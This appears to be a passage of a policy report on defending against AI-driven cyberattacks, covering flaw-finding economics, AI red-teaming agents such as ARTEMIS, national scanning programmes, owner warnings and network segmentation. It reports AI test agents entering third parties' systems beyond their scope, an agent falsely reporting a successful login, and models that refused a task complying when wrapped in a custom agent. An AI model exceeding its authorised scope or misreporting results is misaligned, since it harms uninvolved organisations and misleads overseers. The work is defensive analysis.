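In Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's 2019 model of software flaws, extra investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. At low investment, each side finds a few flaws, rarely the same ones, so better searching gives attackers more flaws to use. As investment grows, defenders eventually find nearly all the flaws, including those that attackers find.

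A simplified version of the model reproduces this pattern. In it, a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share f of them. Defenders fix a share s of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, which leaves attackers with 100f(1 − fs) usable flaws.

| Share each side finds (f) | Usable flaws if defenders fix everything they find | If they fix 80% | If they fix 40% |
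|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 30% | 21 | 23 | 26 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 70% | 21 | 31 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 60 |

The number of usable flaws starts to fall once f passes 1/(2s). If defenders fix half or less of what they find, the number never falls, so giving everyone a better search tool always helps attackers. In that case, faster repair helps defenders more than better search does.

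Anthropic's figures include examples of both cases. Mozilla fixed the flaws it found in Firefox, so its example is close to the first column. By November, maintainers of open-source projects had patched only 12% of the reported flaws, although that share will rise as they work through the reports.

The model assumes that the two searches are independent, which is too pessimistic if both sides use the same tool. If both sides found exactly the same flaws, attackers would have only 100f(1 − s) usable flaws left. With f at 50% and s at 80%, that is 10 instead of 30. The benefit depends on defenders fixing the flaws before attackers use them.

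### The defenders' head start

Restricting access to the strongest models is meant to give defenders that time. Anthropic hoped that Project Glasswing would give the most important defenders a lead, but it expected other companies to develop equally capable models soon. It also noted that publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws. Defenders therefore get a head start mainly on the harder flaws that weaker models miss.

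In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the strongest models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. This gap is a useful guide to how long defenders' lead might last, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or monitor everyone who runs it. The lead could end sooner if an attacker gained access to a restricted model.

Defenders have to find a flaw, the maker has to fix it and owners have to install the patch within that time. If a defender finds a flaw on the first day and the maker takes the traditional 90 days to release a patch, owners have between one and four months to install it. Many will not do so within a month. WannaCry spread widely 59 days after Microsoft released its patch. If the maker met Anthropic's new 30-day deadline, owners would have three to six months, but they would have less time for flaws found later in the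 period.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November, counting from April 2026. By early November, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no recorded fix. This comparison is rough, because the lag was measured on test tasks and may differ for searching real code, and some of the reports were duplicates or minor. Still, the lead looks long enough for a company that repairs its own software to fix its flaws in time, but too short for many volunteer projects.

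Fixes to open-source software are often visible in public code before users receive a new release, so an attacker can learn about a flaw from its fix. A model that reads code well makes this easier. Defenders' head start on a flaw may then end on the day the maintainer repairs it.

### New code adds new flaws

Developers keep adding flaws while others remove them. In the OpenBSD releases after the first one studied, Ozment and Schechter counted 53 known flaws in about 11 million new or changed lines, about five per million. The rate for individual releases ranged from 0 to 33 per million, and the true rates were higher because people had not yet found every flaw.

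Suppose a product starts with 100 undiscovered flaws, and its developers write a million new lines of code a year, adding five more flaws. Each year, defenders find and fix the same percentage of the flaws present at the start of the year. The number of flaws falls as long as defenders fix more than five a year, and eventually levels off when they fix as many as developers add.

| Situation | Flaws added per year | Share fixed per year | Flaws after 5 years | Flaws in the long run |
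|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary development | 5 | 10% | 80 | 50 |
| AI tools triple the amount of new code | 15 | 10% | 120 | 150 |
| The same, with AI-assisted search and repair | 15 | 40% | 42 | 38 |
| The same, but new code has twice as many flaws per line | 30 | 40% | 77 | 75 |
| AI-assisted search also removes two thirds of the 15 new flaws before release | 5 | 40% | 19 | 13 |

These numbers are invented, except for the rough rate of five flaws per million lines. They illustrate how AI-written code could cancel much of the gain from AI-assisted search, even if it is no worse than human code, because there is more of it. The quality of that code matters as much as the quantity, since doubling the flaws per line has the same effect as doubling the number of lines.

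A project can fix flaws quickly and still have many of them. Shi and colleagues found that flaws in Firefox lasted less time on average than flaws in OpenBSD, but Firefox had almost ten times as many per line of code. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones, so most of the improvement they measured probably came from fixing old code.

Developers who find a flaw before releasing their code can fix it without attackers learning from the repair or owners having to install a patch. Anthropic expects searching code before release to become the main long-term benefit of models like Mythos Preview. Memory-safe languages, which rule out some common programming mistakes, would further reduce the number of new flaws. Neither measure helps machines that still run old versions, and each newly published flaw in those versions gives a worm another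 possible way in.

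## Red-teaming live networks before an attacker does

Someone has to test the network itself to find machines that still run an old version of a program or have openings unrelated to code, because searching source code does not reveal them. AI agents have made such tests much cheaper, but people still have to get permission, prevent damage and persuade owners to act on the results.

### Openings that exist only in deployed networks

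Some weaknesses arise only when people install and use software, so searching the code cannot find them. For example, someone may leave a default password unchanged, or set up a server for a trial and forget about it. An employee may also use the same password on two systems, which lets an attacker who steals it from one enter the other.

Fabian (2026), who heads Google's red teams, writes in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* that most organisations struggle with weak passwords, login details left on disk and accounts with too many rights. Fabian expects attackers' AI agents to be very good at finding these weaknesses and using them to move through a network.

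Well-designed devices can still be vulnerable. Japan's NOTICE programme checks the country's internet-connected devices for weak passwords and other vulnerabilities. By January 2025 it had found them in 57 models released since 2020, after new device security rules took effect. According to *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* (Takashima, 2026), a presentation by one of the programme's staff, 45 of the 57 were certified as meeting the rules. Some owners had kept the factory password, in some cases because the device let them put off changing it, and others had chosen a weak one.

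### The steps of a wide programme

A programme that tested many organisations would need seven steps. Different people could carry them out, and each step can fail in its own way.

| Step | Who could do it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List the machines | The owner, helped by companies that scan the internet | The owner has forgotten some machines or never knew about them |
| Obtain authority | The owner, or a legislature or court | Suppliers or cloud companies own some of the machines |
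| Scan for exposed services | A national agency, internet provider or security company | The scan overloads a fragile machine, or cannot reach internal ones |
| Attempt entry and stop at a harmless proof | Professional testers, with or without AI agents | The attempt crashes a service, alters data or hits someone else's machine |
| Tell the owner | The tester, or the owner's internet provider | Nobody knows whom to contact, or the warning looks like spam |
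| Retest | The tester | A machine that has changed its address looks repaired |
| Repeat as systems change | The owner and the tester | New openings appear between tests |

A tester can harmlessly prove that an intruder could get in, for example by recording the name of the account they reached while leaving the customer records alone. This proof makes the finding credible to an owner who might otherwise dismiss it as theoretical.

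A red team also has to look for machines that are missing from the owner's list. In July 2026 attackers took over controllers at American water utilities and locked out the operators, which led to notices telling residents to boil their water. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) notes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned after these attacks about mobile modems that operators or suppliers had installed. Utilities may have no record of these modems, and their routine scans may miss them. A red team that works only from the owner's list would miss them too.

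### National scanning programmes

Several governments already carry out the scanning step on a large scale. CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services* describes a free service for American organisations that looks for machines exposed to the internet and sends daily alerts about urgent findings. Joining is optional for most organisations, but a 2026 CISA directive requires federal agencies to keep their systems open to the scans and to confirm their exposed addresses every quarter.

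The number of critical infrastructure organisations enrolled in the service roughly doubled, from 3,874 in August 2022 to 7,791 in August 2024. Enterprise Security Tech's *Critical Infrastructure Fights Back* reports this as a 201% increase, but the second figure is 201% of the first, which is an increase of 101%. Coverage is still small, given that the United States has about 150,000 public water systems alone.

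Members also fixed flaws faster over those two years. Cybersecurity Dive reports that their average repair time fell from 60 days to 30. An organisation that acquires two new flaws a month would have about four open at any time if repairs took 60 days, and about two if they took 30. Infosecurity Magazine's *Remediation Times Drop Sharply as Cyber Hygiene Take Up Surges* reports that exploitable services fell from 12 per member to about eight.

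Even after that second improvement, an intruder could still have a good chance of getting in. If each exposed service gives an intruder a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 72% with 12 services and 57% with eight. CISA called the effect moderate, but the figures do not prove that scanning caused the improvement, because there was no comparison group and the membership changed as it grew. Organisations that volunteer for scans probably care more about security than those that do not.

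Since 2022, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has scanned internet-facing systems hosted in the UK for selected serious flaws. Owners do not have to sign up, but they can ask the Centre to leave out their addresses. The scan makes ordinary connections and records how each system responds, but does not try to log in.

Japan's programme does try to log in to devices. *The “NOTICE” Project to Survey IoT Devices and to Alert Users* (2019) announced the survey, which is run by the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a government research agency. Logging in to strangers' devices would normally be a crime, so Japan changed the law that governs the institute. According to Infosec Institute's *Japan’s IoT scanning project looks for vulnerable IoT devices*, the 2018 change allowed such access for five years, and the original plan was to try about a hundred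 passwords. NICT later put the number at several hundred, chosen because they are simple or factory settings. When a login succeeds, NICT informs the internet provider, which contacts the customer.

Japan's NOTICE survey covered about 110 million addresses in the financial year 2019, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. About 100,000 of these allowed a login attempt, and the survey logged in to 2,249, or roughly one in 49,000 of those covered. Later surveys found more, perhaps partly because the programme had widened its checks. *パスワード設定不備の IoT 機器における悪用リスクの実態解明* (2024), a study of the devices that NOTICE finds, puts the number as high as 10,000 or more.

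Even the higher number is probably too low. Mirai, a worm that has spread through cameras and routers with default passwords since 2016, closes the login service on each device it infects to keep out rival malware, and this also keeps out NOTICE. The same study concludes that the devices NOTICE detects are therefore very likely ones that Mirai has not yet infected, so a password survey misses many infected devices, which most need attention.

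The largest repairs in Japan came through internet providers and device suppliers rather than individual owners. Takashima describes a router built into the walls of apartments, whose settings page anyone on the internet could open. NOTICE detected about 90% fewer of these routers after one internet provider blocked outside access to them. In another case, a Japanese supplier released repaired software for a router while NOTICE sent out warnings, and the number of devices trying to spread malware fell from about 6,000 to 2,000. By December 2025, 96 internet providers and 10 device makers were taking part in NOTICE.

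All these programmes mainly scan machines from the internet. The Toronto worm started inside the network and spread between machines that an outside scan might not have reached. NICT has begun offering government agencies more thorough scans by agreement and plans a check that works from inside a network. For now, an organisation that wants to know how far an intruder could get usually has to bring in a red team.

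### AI agents against professional testers

Red-teaming is expensive because skilled people do most of it by hand. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do it instead. Ten professional testers and several agents looked for openings in a large research university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines.

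The university scanned the network every month, set deadlines for repairs, and required firewalls and strict patching. Each participant received an ordinary student's account and worked from an identical machine. The professionals each received $2,000 and could actively work for up to ten hours.

Lin and colleagues also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model lists tasks and assigns them to other models, with instructions written for each task. A separate component checks that each finding is relevant and reproducible before ARTEMIS submits it. The system regularly summarises its progress and starts afresh from the summary, which allows it to work for much longer than most agents. The team ran two versions for 16 hours each but counted only the findings from each version's first ten hours.

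Participants earned points for the severity of each vulnerability and for the skill needed to find and exploit it. The table shows the two best professionals and every agent that produced findings.

| Rank out of 15 | Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
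| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The scoring deliberately favoured difficult exploits over easy ones, which is the wrong emphasis for stopping a worm, but ARTEMIS would also have come second on severity alone. Participants also lost points for confirming a vulnerability without exploiting it. The opposite incentive would be better for a wide programme, because confirmation alone is safer.

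GPT-5 ranked seventh when run in ARTEMIS but 11th and last in the other two systems, so its rank depended heavily on the surrounding program. Two other agents refused the task, although the same underlying models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS. A model's refusals are therefore weak protection against someone who builds their own agent around it.

False alarms were the agents' clearest weakness. Two of the 11 findings from the better version of ARTEMIS were invalid, as were five of the 11 from the other version. The professionals together submitted 71 findings, of which only two were invalid. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

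ARTEMIS also worked poorly with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control tool that had a web interface. ARTEMIS reported minor problems with the same tool and moved on. However, both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server. None of the professionals did, because their browsers would not open its page.

The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four openings it had missed. It found each of them at least once, which suggests it had more trouble noticing openings than exploiting them. The models in the study date from 2025, and a better model might well improve on this.

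The comparison is small, with only one run for each version of ARTEMIS, so chance could easily explain a difference of a few places in the ranking. The university's staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The results therefore show how well agents can find openings, but not whether they could do so unnoticed.

The most important result for advance repair may be about the network rather than the agents. Despite the monthly scans and strict patching, every professional found at least one critical vulnerability that gave them control of a system. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, but no one found more than 13 (27%). Most of them found the same two, while most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

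A single test therefore leaves most openings in place, but it probably reveals the most obvious ones, which a worm would also be likely to find.

### What testing 100,000 organisations might cost

The better version of ARTEMIS, which came second, cost $944 in fees to AI companies to run for 16 hours, or $59 an hour. The cheaper version cost $291, or $18 an hour, but it came seventh and nearly half its findings were wrong. Lin and colleagues compare the $18 figure with $60 an hour for a professional, which is about what the better version cost.

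The fees also don't cover human work. A researcher watched every run and could stop it, while a member of the university's staff monitored the network. The following table gives a rough estimate for testing 100,000 organisations once a year. It assumes that every test resembles the one at the university, that one person watches each run, and that checking a finding takes an hour. It puts the cost of both watching and checking at $60 an hour.

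| | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | ARTEMIS with a mix of models |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | $29 million | $94 million |
| Watching the runs | $96 million | $96 million |
| Checking 1.1 million findings | $66 million | $66 million |
| Total | $191 million | $256 million |
| Valid findings | 600,000 | 900,000 |
| Invalid findings | 500,000 | 200,000 |

The total comes to about $1,900 or $2,600 per organisation, which is modest for a hospital but perhaps not for a village water company. Model fees make up only 15% to 37% of it, so cheaper models would have a limited effect on the total unless one person could safely watch many runs at once. Watching and checking would occupy about 1,350 people full time.

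The real figure could be much higher or lower. Most organisations have far fewer than 8,000 machines, so a test would take less time and produce fewer findings. But the estimate leaves out obtaining permission, handling accidents, retesting and repairs. Owners would have up to 900,000 valid findings to deal with. As with open-source software, a faster search could just shift the delay from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them.

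An organisation can build its own testing more gradually. Fabian advises red teams to automate one part of an exercise at a time, such as mapping the network or moving from one machine to the next. They can keep each part as a separate agent and connect them later through a coordinating program. He expects that after a handful of exercises, a team will have a system that can simulate a complete attack. His article gives advice and predictions but no results from Google's own use, so it does not show how well the method works.

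Fabian argues that defenders start with an advantage because they know their own networks. This is true of Google, but less true of a utility with modems that nobody recorded. He also warns that the tools and documentation a company prepares for its own AI agents will help an intruder's agents.

Organisations without a red team will need outside help. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, October 2026) reported that Anthropic had offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states and to large infrastructure operators. The support can include red-teaming. Anthropic said it would begin with a small group of providers to learn what works.

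### Whether owners act on a warning

Unlike an invited tester, someone who finds an opening by scanning the internet often does not know whom to tell. Censys, which sells internet-scanning data, counts about 134,000 exposed machines running industrial control systems, some 70% of them on consumer or mobile networks. Public records for an address on these networks usually name the telephone company, which does not control the equipment and may not know who operates it.

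Several experiments have measured what happens when researchers warn owners anyway. For *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues randomly divided 44,790 vulnerable websites into five groups in January 2016. They sent warnings about four of the groups through different channels, including the registered owner's email address and the hosting company, and kept the fifth as a control. Most of the sites ran WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and had a known flaw with a patch available. The other 925 were popular sites with flaws specific to each site, which their operators probably didn't know about.

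Çetin, Gañán and colleagues later studied a European internet provider in *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019). Some of its customers had devices that attackers could use to flood other people's systems with traffic. The provider emailed some of these customers and quarantined others, redirecting almost every web page they tried to visit to an explanation of the problem.

| Warning | Recipients | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without one |
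|---|---|---|---|
| Messages about WordPress flaws | 35,092 sites | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Messages about previously unreported flaws | 740 sites | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Email from an internet provider | 249 customers | 76% | over half |
| Quarantine by an internet provider | 327 customers | 87% | over half |

In the website experiment, the warnings led to about 960 more repairs than the control group's rate would predict, or fewer than three for every hundred sites. The main problem was delivery, as Stock and colleagues could confirm that only 5.8% of the warnings reached anyone. About 40% of owners who read a warning fixed the flaw. That is much better than the overall rate, but it suggests that most sites would have stayed vulnerable even if every warning had arrived.

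Warnings made the most difference where owners had no other way to learn of the problem. Many WordPress sites receive updates anyway, so a large share of the control group became safe without a warning. The gain for the other sites may be slightly overstated, because nine of them shared a component that its supplier repaired, and none happened to be in the control group. Without those repairs, the rate is still about 11%.

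*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar experiment on thousands of network operators, some of whom had left industrial control systems open to the internet. Detailed emails sent directly to the registered contact worked best, with about 11% more contacts acting than in the control group. Still, most contacts did nothing, and many who acted fixed only some of their machines. A second warning did not help.

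The customers in Çetin and colleagues' study responded much better, perhaps because the warning came from a company they knew. But the rates are probably too high, because the researchers counted a device as fixed if it no longer appeared in a month of later scans, and some devices disappear from scans for other reasons. The 11-percentage-point difference between quarantine and email is more informative than either rate. In a separate trial with 220 customers whose devices were infected with Mirai, quarantine cleaned 92% within two weeks, while email did no better than sending no notification.

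Quarantine is hard to use widely. The provider could quarantine only 100 of its roughly two million customers at a time, and infected machines took many of those places. About 16% of the customers it notified refused to change how they used their device, and 11% complained about the disruption. Cutting off a hospital or a water utility to make it repair a server could do more harm than the vulnerability itself.

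Email warnings also look like fraud. When NICT observed people going through an inbox containing a NOTICE warning, only 5% picked it out as relevant to them. Of the others who noticed it, 89% took it for spam or thought it had nothing to do with them. After reading it, 83% found it suspicious. Internet providers also told NICT that companies respond quickly, but private customers are hard to reach, do not believe their device is vulnerable, and often cannot tell which device the warning refers to.

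Researchers still have not solved the contact problem. *Make notifications great again* describes how a warning can go to the wrong person, or to the right person, who then distrusts or misunderstands it, and notes that these failures multiply as the number of warnings grows. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still lists reliable contact information as a challenge. A programme that asks for permission first avoids much of this difficulty, because the owner who gives permission also names a contact and expects a report. But the most careless owners are the least likely to sign up.

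### Retesting and repeating

Li and colleagues found many partial repairs, so an owner's word that a problem is fixed is weak evidence, and the tester has to test again. Retesting over the internet can be misleading because many providers regularly give their customers new addresses. If a vulnerable device has moved to a new address, a scanner checking the old one no longer finds it and may count it as repaired.

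*Thousands of Exposed Fuel Gauges Just Left the Internet*, by the security company Bitsight, shows how to check whether a fall in exposed devices is real. The number of exposed fuel-tank gauges fell by 56% in the United States in the first half of 2026 and by about 26% elsewhere. Bitsight compared the fall with a smaller group of gauges on similar networks, scanned in the same way, whose numbers had stayed steady. Changing addresses would have affected both groups, so most of the American decline was probably real. Attackers had reportedly targeted American gauges, and the timing suggests that news of an attack can lead owners to act.

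A test can find only the openings that exist when it takes place. If openings appear at random through the year, an annual test will find each one six months after it appears, on average. Monthly tests would cut this to about two weeks, but at the costs estimated above they would cost 100,000 organisations between $2.3 billion and $3.1 billion a year in total. It would be cheaper to scan each network continuously, which is mostly automatic, and send in a red team only after a major change or when a scan finds a new machine or service.

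### Permission and the law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised, and good intentions are not a defence. American law is similar, although since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people who do security research in good faith. That policy does not stop private lawsuits. A hosting company threatened to sue Stock and colleagues on the second day of their experiment, even though they had designed their checks to be unobtrusive.

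An owner can authorise a test in writing, but only for machines that the owner controls. A company's website may run on a cloud provider's servers, and its heating may depend on a supplier's equipment. A worm would move between all of these, but a tester has to stop wherever ownership changes or get another permission.

A state can authorise access without asking each owner, as Japan did for NOTICE, but such a law has to be narrow to be acceptable. Japan's law allows NICT to try weak passwords in order to warn people, which is much less intrusive than exploring a network from inside. A general right for any agency to break into private companies would be hard to justify, and the list of vulnerabilities it collected would be valuable to attackers.

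American courts have gone further in some emergencies. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a warrant, had removed back doors that intruders had left on hundreds of Microsoft email servers. The FBI did not patch the flaw the intruders had used, so it remained until the owners acted. In a later operation against malware on hundreds of small routers, the FBI also blocked reinfection, but only until somebody restarted the router. In both operations, attackers had already compromised the machines. Courts may be more reluctant to let the police alter machines that are merely vulnerable, because the harm is still hypothetical and the state would be at fault if a repair failed.

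### Worms that repair machines

Because warnings work poorly, people have sometimes proposed a worm that repairs the machines it enters. Somebody tried this in August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows. The new worm, Welchia, entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch.

Welchia searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic clogged networks, including the one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. A month later it disrupted the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. It also restarted computers to complete the patch, whatever they were doing.

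A more careful author could have reduced the traffic, but only by making the worm less useful. To overtake a harmful worm already spreading, a helpful one has to spread faster, which usually means more attempts per machine. Its author also cannot test the repair on every kind of system beforehand. If the patch broke 1% of machines and the worm reached 100,000, the owners of 1,000 broken machines would not know what had happened or whom to call. An AI-driven repair worm would be worse, because its author would not know in advance how it would enter each machine.

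### Test agents that leave their scope

An invited red team can cause similar harm by accident. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI models in misconfigured tests had entered real systems belonging to third parties. Nobody had meant to attack those systems, but the models were capable enough that mistakes in the test setup led to break-ins.

No agent left its scope in Lin and colleagues' study, but a handful of closely watched runs provides little evidence about rare accidents. If one run in 10,000 left its scope, a programme of 100,000 tests a year would break into about ten organisations that had never agreed to take part.

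Telling an agent which machines it may attack is not enough. If a practice network will do, the tester can cut it off from the internet completely and check the isolation before the agent starts. The tester cannot isolate a live network like this, so a firewall outside the agent's control should block every address the owner has not approved. Someone also has to confirm that the approved addresses still belong to the owner, because an outdated list could lead the agent to attack someone else's machines.

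The tester also needs a reliable way to stop the agent. Lin and colleagues could end the program, shut down the machine it ran on or cut that machine's network connection, so no single failure would have left them without control. A red-teaming agent should also have no means of copying itself to the machines it enters. It can prove that a vulnerability exists without doing so, and a copy could keep running after the tester had stopped the original.

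## Reducing the attack surface without finding each flaw

Searching code and red-teaming networks help close only the vulnerabilities that somebody finds. Other measures close a whole class of vulnerabilities at once, including undiscovered ones, by removing something an intruder needs. These measures can be hard to adopt because the owner often needs the same thing.

### Services and software that nobody needs

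An intruder cannot attack a service that is not running, whatever flaws it contains. Requiring a login before a service does anything else has a similar effect, because strangers can then reach only a small part of its code.

In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows remote-control service that a worm could have used. Two weeks later the security researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet and determined the state of about 3.6 million machines offering the service. About 1.4 million had the patch, and 920,000 were vulnerable. The other 1.2 million required a login before anyone could reach the flaw. This setting protected nearly as many machines as the patch and had been doing so before anyone knew about the flaw, though it would not have stopped a worm with a valid password.

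Removing unneeded code works the same way. In *Less is More* (2019), Babak Amin Azad, Pierre Laperdrix and Nick Nikiforakis recorded which parts of four popular web applications ran during ordinary use and deleted the rest. The applications still worked and were up to 46% smaller. The deleted code included tens of past vulnerabilities.

The main risk is removing something that matters. An administrator can log a service for a month and switch it off if nobody uses it, but a month's log can miss a program that needs the service only once a year, such as the one that prepares the annual accounts. Old industrial equipment may also depend on an insecure service that its maker will never replace.

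### Kimwolf

Owners of household devices often cannot make such changes themselves. Kimwolf is a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that its operators use to knock websites offline and relay traffic for others. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported that by January 2026 the security company Synthient was tracking more than 2 million devices infected by Kimwolf. Two thirds were Android TV boxes with no authentication. Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, bought several of the most common models and found that nearly all of them came with a debugging service switched on. Makers need this service only for testing, but it gives full control of the device to anyone who can connect to it.

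Counting internet addresses overstates the size of the botnet, because home connections often change address. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 12 million addresses a week, six times the number of devices.

Most of these devices were behind a home router, which normally blocks connections from outside. Kimwolf's operators reached them through residential proxy services, which rent out people's home internet connections, often without their meaningful consent. A guest's phone with proxy software on it could expose every device on the host's Wi-Fi.

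The makers could have prevented most of this cheaply by switching off the debugging service before sale. But many of the boxes come with malicious software already installed, so some makers or their suppliers may not want to help. Large online shops, including Amazon and Walmart, have sold such boxes and could stop. Internet providers can block connections from outside, as one did for Japan's apartment routers, but this does little when the intruder comes through a device already in the home. Owners can unplug the box, but most can't easily tell that it is infected.

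The proxy companies were well placed to act. In December 2025 Brundage warned 11 of them. IPIDEA, the largest and the only one he had seen Kimwolf use, then blocked its customers from reaching other devices in the home. This closed one route to a very large number of devices without repairing any of them. They remained vulnerable to anyone who found another route, and Kimwolf was still active in February.

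Seizing a botnet's control servers does not close the openings either. After one such takedown, Kimwolf grew from almost nothing to 2 million devices in a couple of days. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* announced a further operation with Canada and Germany in March 2026 against Kimwolf and three other botnets. KrebsOnSecurity's *Tag Archives* records that in November Google and its partners dismantled another botnet, made up of 1.3 million TV boxes sold with malicious software.

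An AI-driven worm might have no control servers to seize. Anthropic used Kimwolf to make what its researchers called a rough estimate of how such a worm might spread through household devices, according to AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026).

### Product security law

Governments have begun to regulate device makers, who can change a setting on every device they sell. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which has applied since 29 April 2024, bans shared default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet. Each device must have its own password or let the owner set one. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and say how long they will provide security updates, though the law sets no minimum period.

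The password rule removes the shared factory passwords that Mirai relied on, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a TV box whose debugging service requires no password.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is broader. From 11 December 2027, connected products sold in the EU must have secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and a limited attack surface. Makers must generally provide security updates for at least five years. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the date for makers to begin reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

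Enforcement will be hardest for devices like those in Kimwolf, which small brands sell under constantly changing names. Regulators can pursue importers and shops instead, but they have to find the product first. Certification also doesn't prove that a device is safe, as Japan's NOTICE programme found.

Neither law makes owners replace the devices they already have. Suppose that every old device is exploitable, that no new one is, and that people keep each device for eight years, replacing an eighth of the total each year. If replacement starts in December 2027, the exploitable share will stay above the 26% threshold from the earlier worked example until late 2033.

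### Memory-safe languages

In C and C++, programmers have to make sure that a program uses only the memory it should. A mistake can let an outsider read secret data or run code on the machine. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes. Rust, for example, does so mainly by not building code that breaks its rules, although programmers can switch off some of the checks where they need to.

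Google has written a growing share of new code for its Android phone software in memory-safe languages. It reported that memory-safety flaws found each year fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 35%. By 2024 the number was below 50 and the share was 24%. In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time.

Memory-safety flaws' share of the total exaggerates the improvement, because it also falls when people find more flaws of other kinds. Google's figures imply that the other flaws rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 158 in 2022, so the total fell by only about 17%, even though memory-safety flaws fell by 62%. But memory-safety flaws are often among the most dangerous, so the gain in security may well be larger than the fall in the total.

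Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert explain that flaws are concentrated in new code because people gradually find and fix those in older code. They estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, a half-life of 1.7 to 2.8 years. At that rate, a team that stopped adding unsafe code would have 14% to 29% of its memory-safety flaws left after five years.

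These estimates depend on the tools people had at the time, and Mozilla's results with Firefox suggest that old code may contain far more flaws. A particularly exposed project may therefore need to rewrite some old code as well.

In 2025 Google estimated 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The Rust figure is uncertain because it rests on a single flaw in about five million lines. Google caught that flaw before release.

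Changing programming languages is slow, and many devices will run their old software until somebody throws them away. Changing languages also does not fix weak passwords or careless permissions, which the Toronto worm exploited too.

### Dividing the network

Segmentation can stop a worm without closing any openings, because the spread model applies between segments as well as between machines. Suppose a worm takes over all 30 machines in a segment, and each has an average of 0.1 permitted connections to machines in other segments. If each connection leads to a different segment and an attack succeeds with the earlier probability of 0.387, one infected segment infects an average of 30 × 0.1 × 0.387 = 1.16 others, and the worm keeps spreading. With 0.05 connections per machine, one segment infects an average of only 0.58 others, and the worm dies out after infecting an average of about 2.4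 segments, including the first.

The two cases differ by only one and a half connections per segment. An administrator who allows two extra connections so that people can print could put the worm back above the threshold.

Retries shrink the margin further. If the worm makes three independent attempts over each connection, its chance of success rises from 39% to 77%. With an average of one and a half connections per segment, each infected segment would then infect 1.15 others. A worm that could keep trying until it succeeded would die out only if segments averaged fewer than one usable connection each. Owners can help by repairing the machines at the ends of permitted connections first. If they fully secured half of these machines, each infected segment would infect at most 0.75 others on average, however often the worm tried.

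Making segments smaller also helps, but the benefit is limited. Splitting a department in two turns some of its internal connections into connections between segments, and many of these must stay open because staff still need them. Nearly every segment also needs access to the servers that check passwords, store backups and distribute updates. An intruder who takes control of one of these servers can reach much of the network.

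Two groups of machines can also keep a worm going together when neither could do so alone. Suppose each infected office computer or server infects 0.6 machines of its own kind and 0.5 of the other kind. The worm would die out in either group alone, but it keeps spreading across both because each infected machine infects 1.1 others in total. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a similar example for two groups of AI agents. Their combined reproduction number is 1.092, and it falls to 0.381 with controls on outside connections and on what persists in the agents. Both examples use invented inputs, not measurements.

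Zero trust takes segmentation further by not trusting a machine merely because it is inside the network. A checkpoint approves each connection according to who is asking, the condition of their device and what they want to reach. It can withdraw approval, for example if the device behaves oddly. This makes a stolen password less useful on an unfamiliar machine. It helps less if the worm controls an approved machine and uses it only to reach systems that the machine's owner normally reaches.

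There is little direct evidence of how much either measure would slow an AI-driven worm, because the Toronto worm ran only on a flat network.

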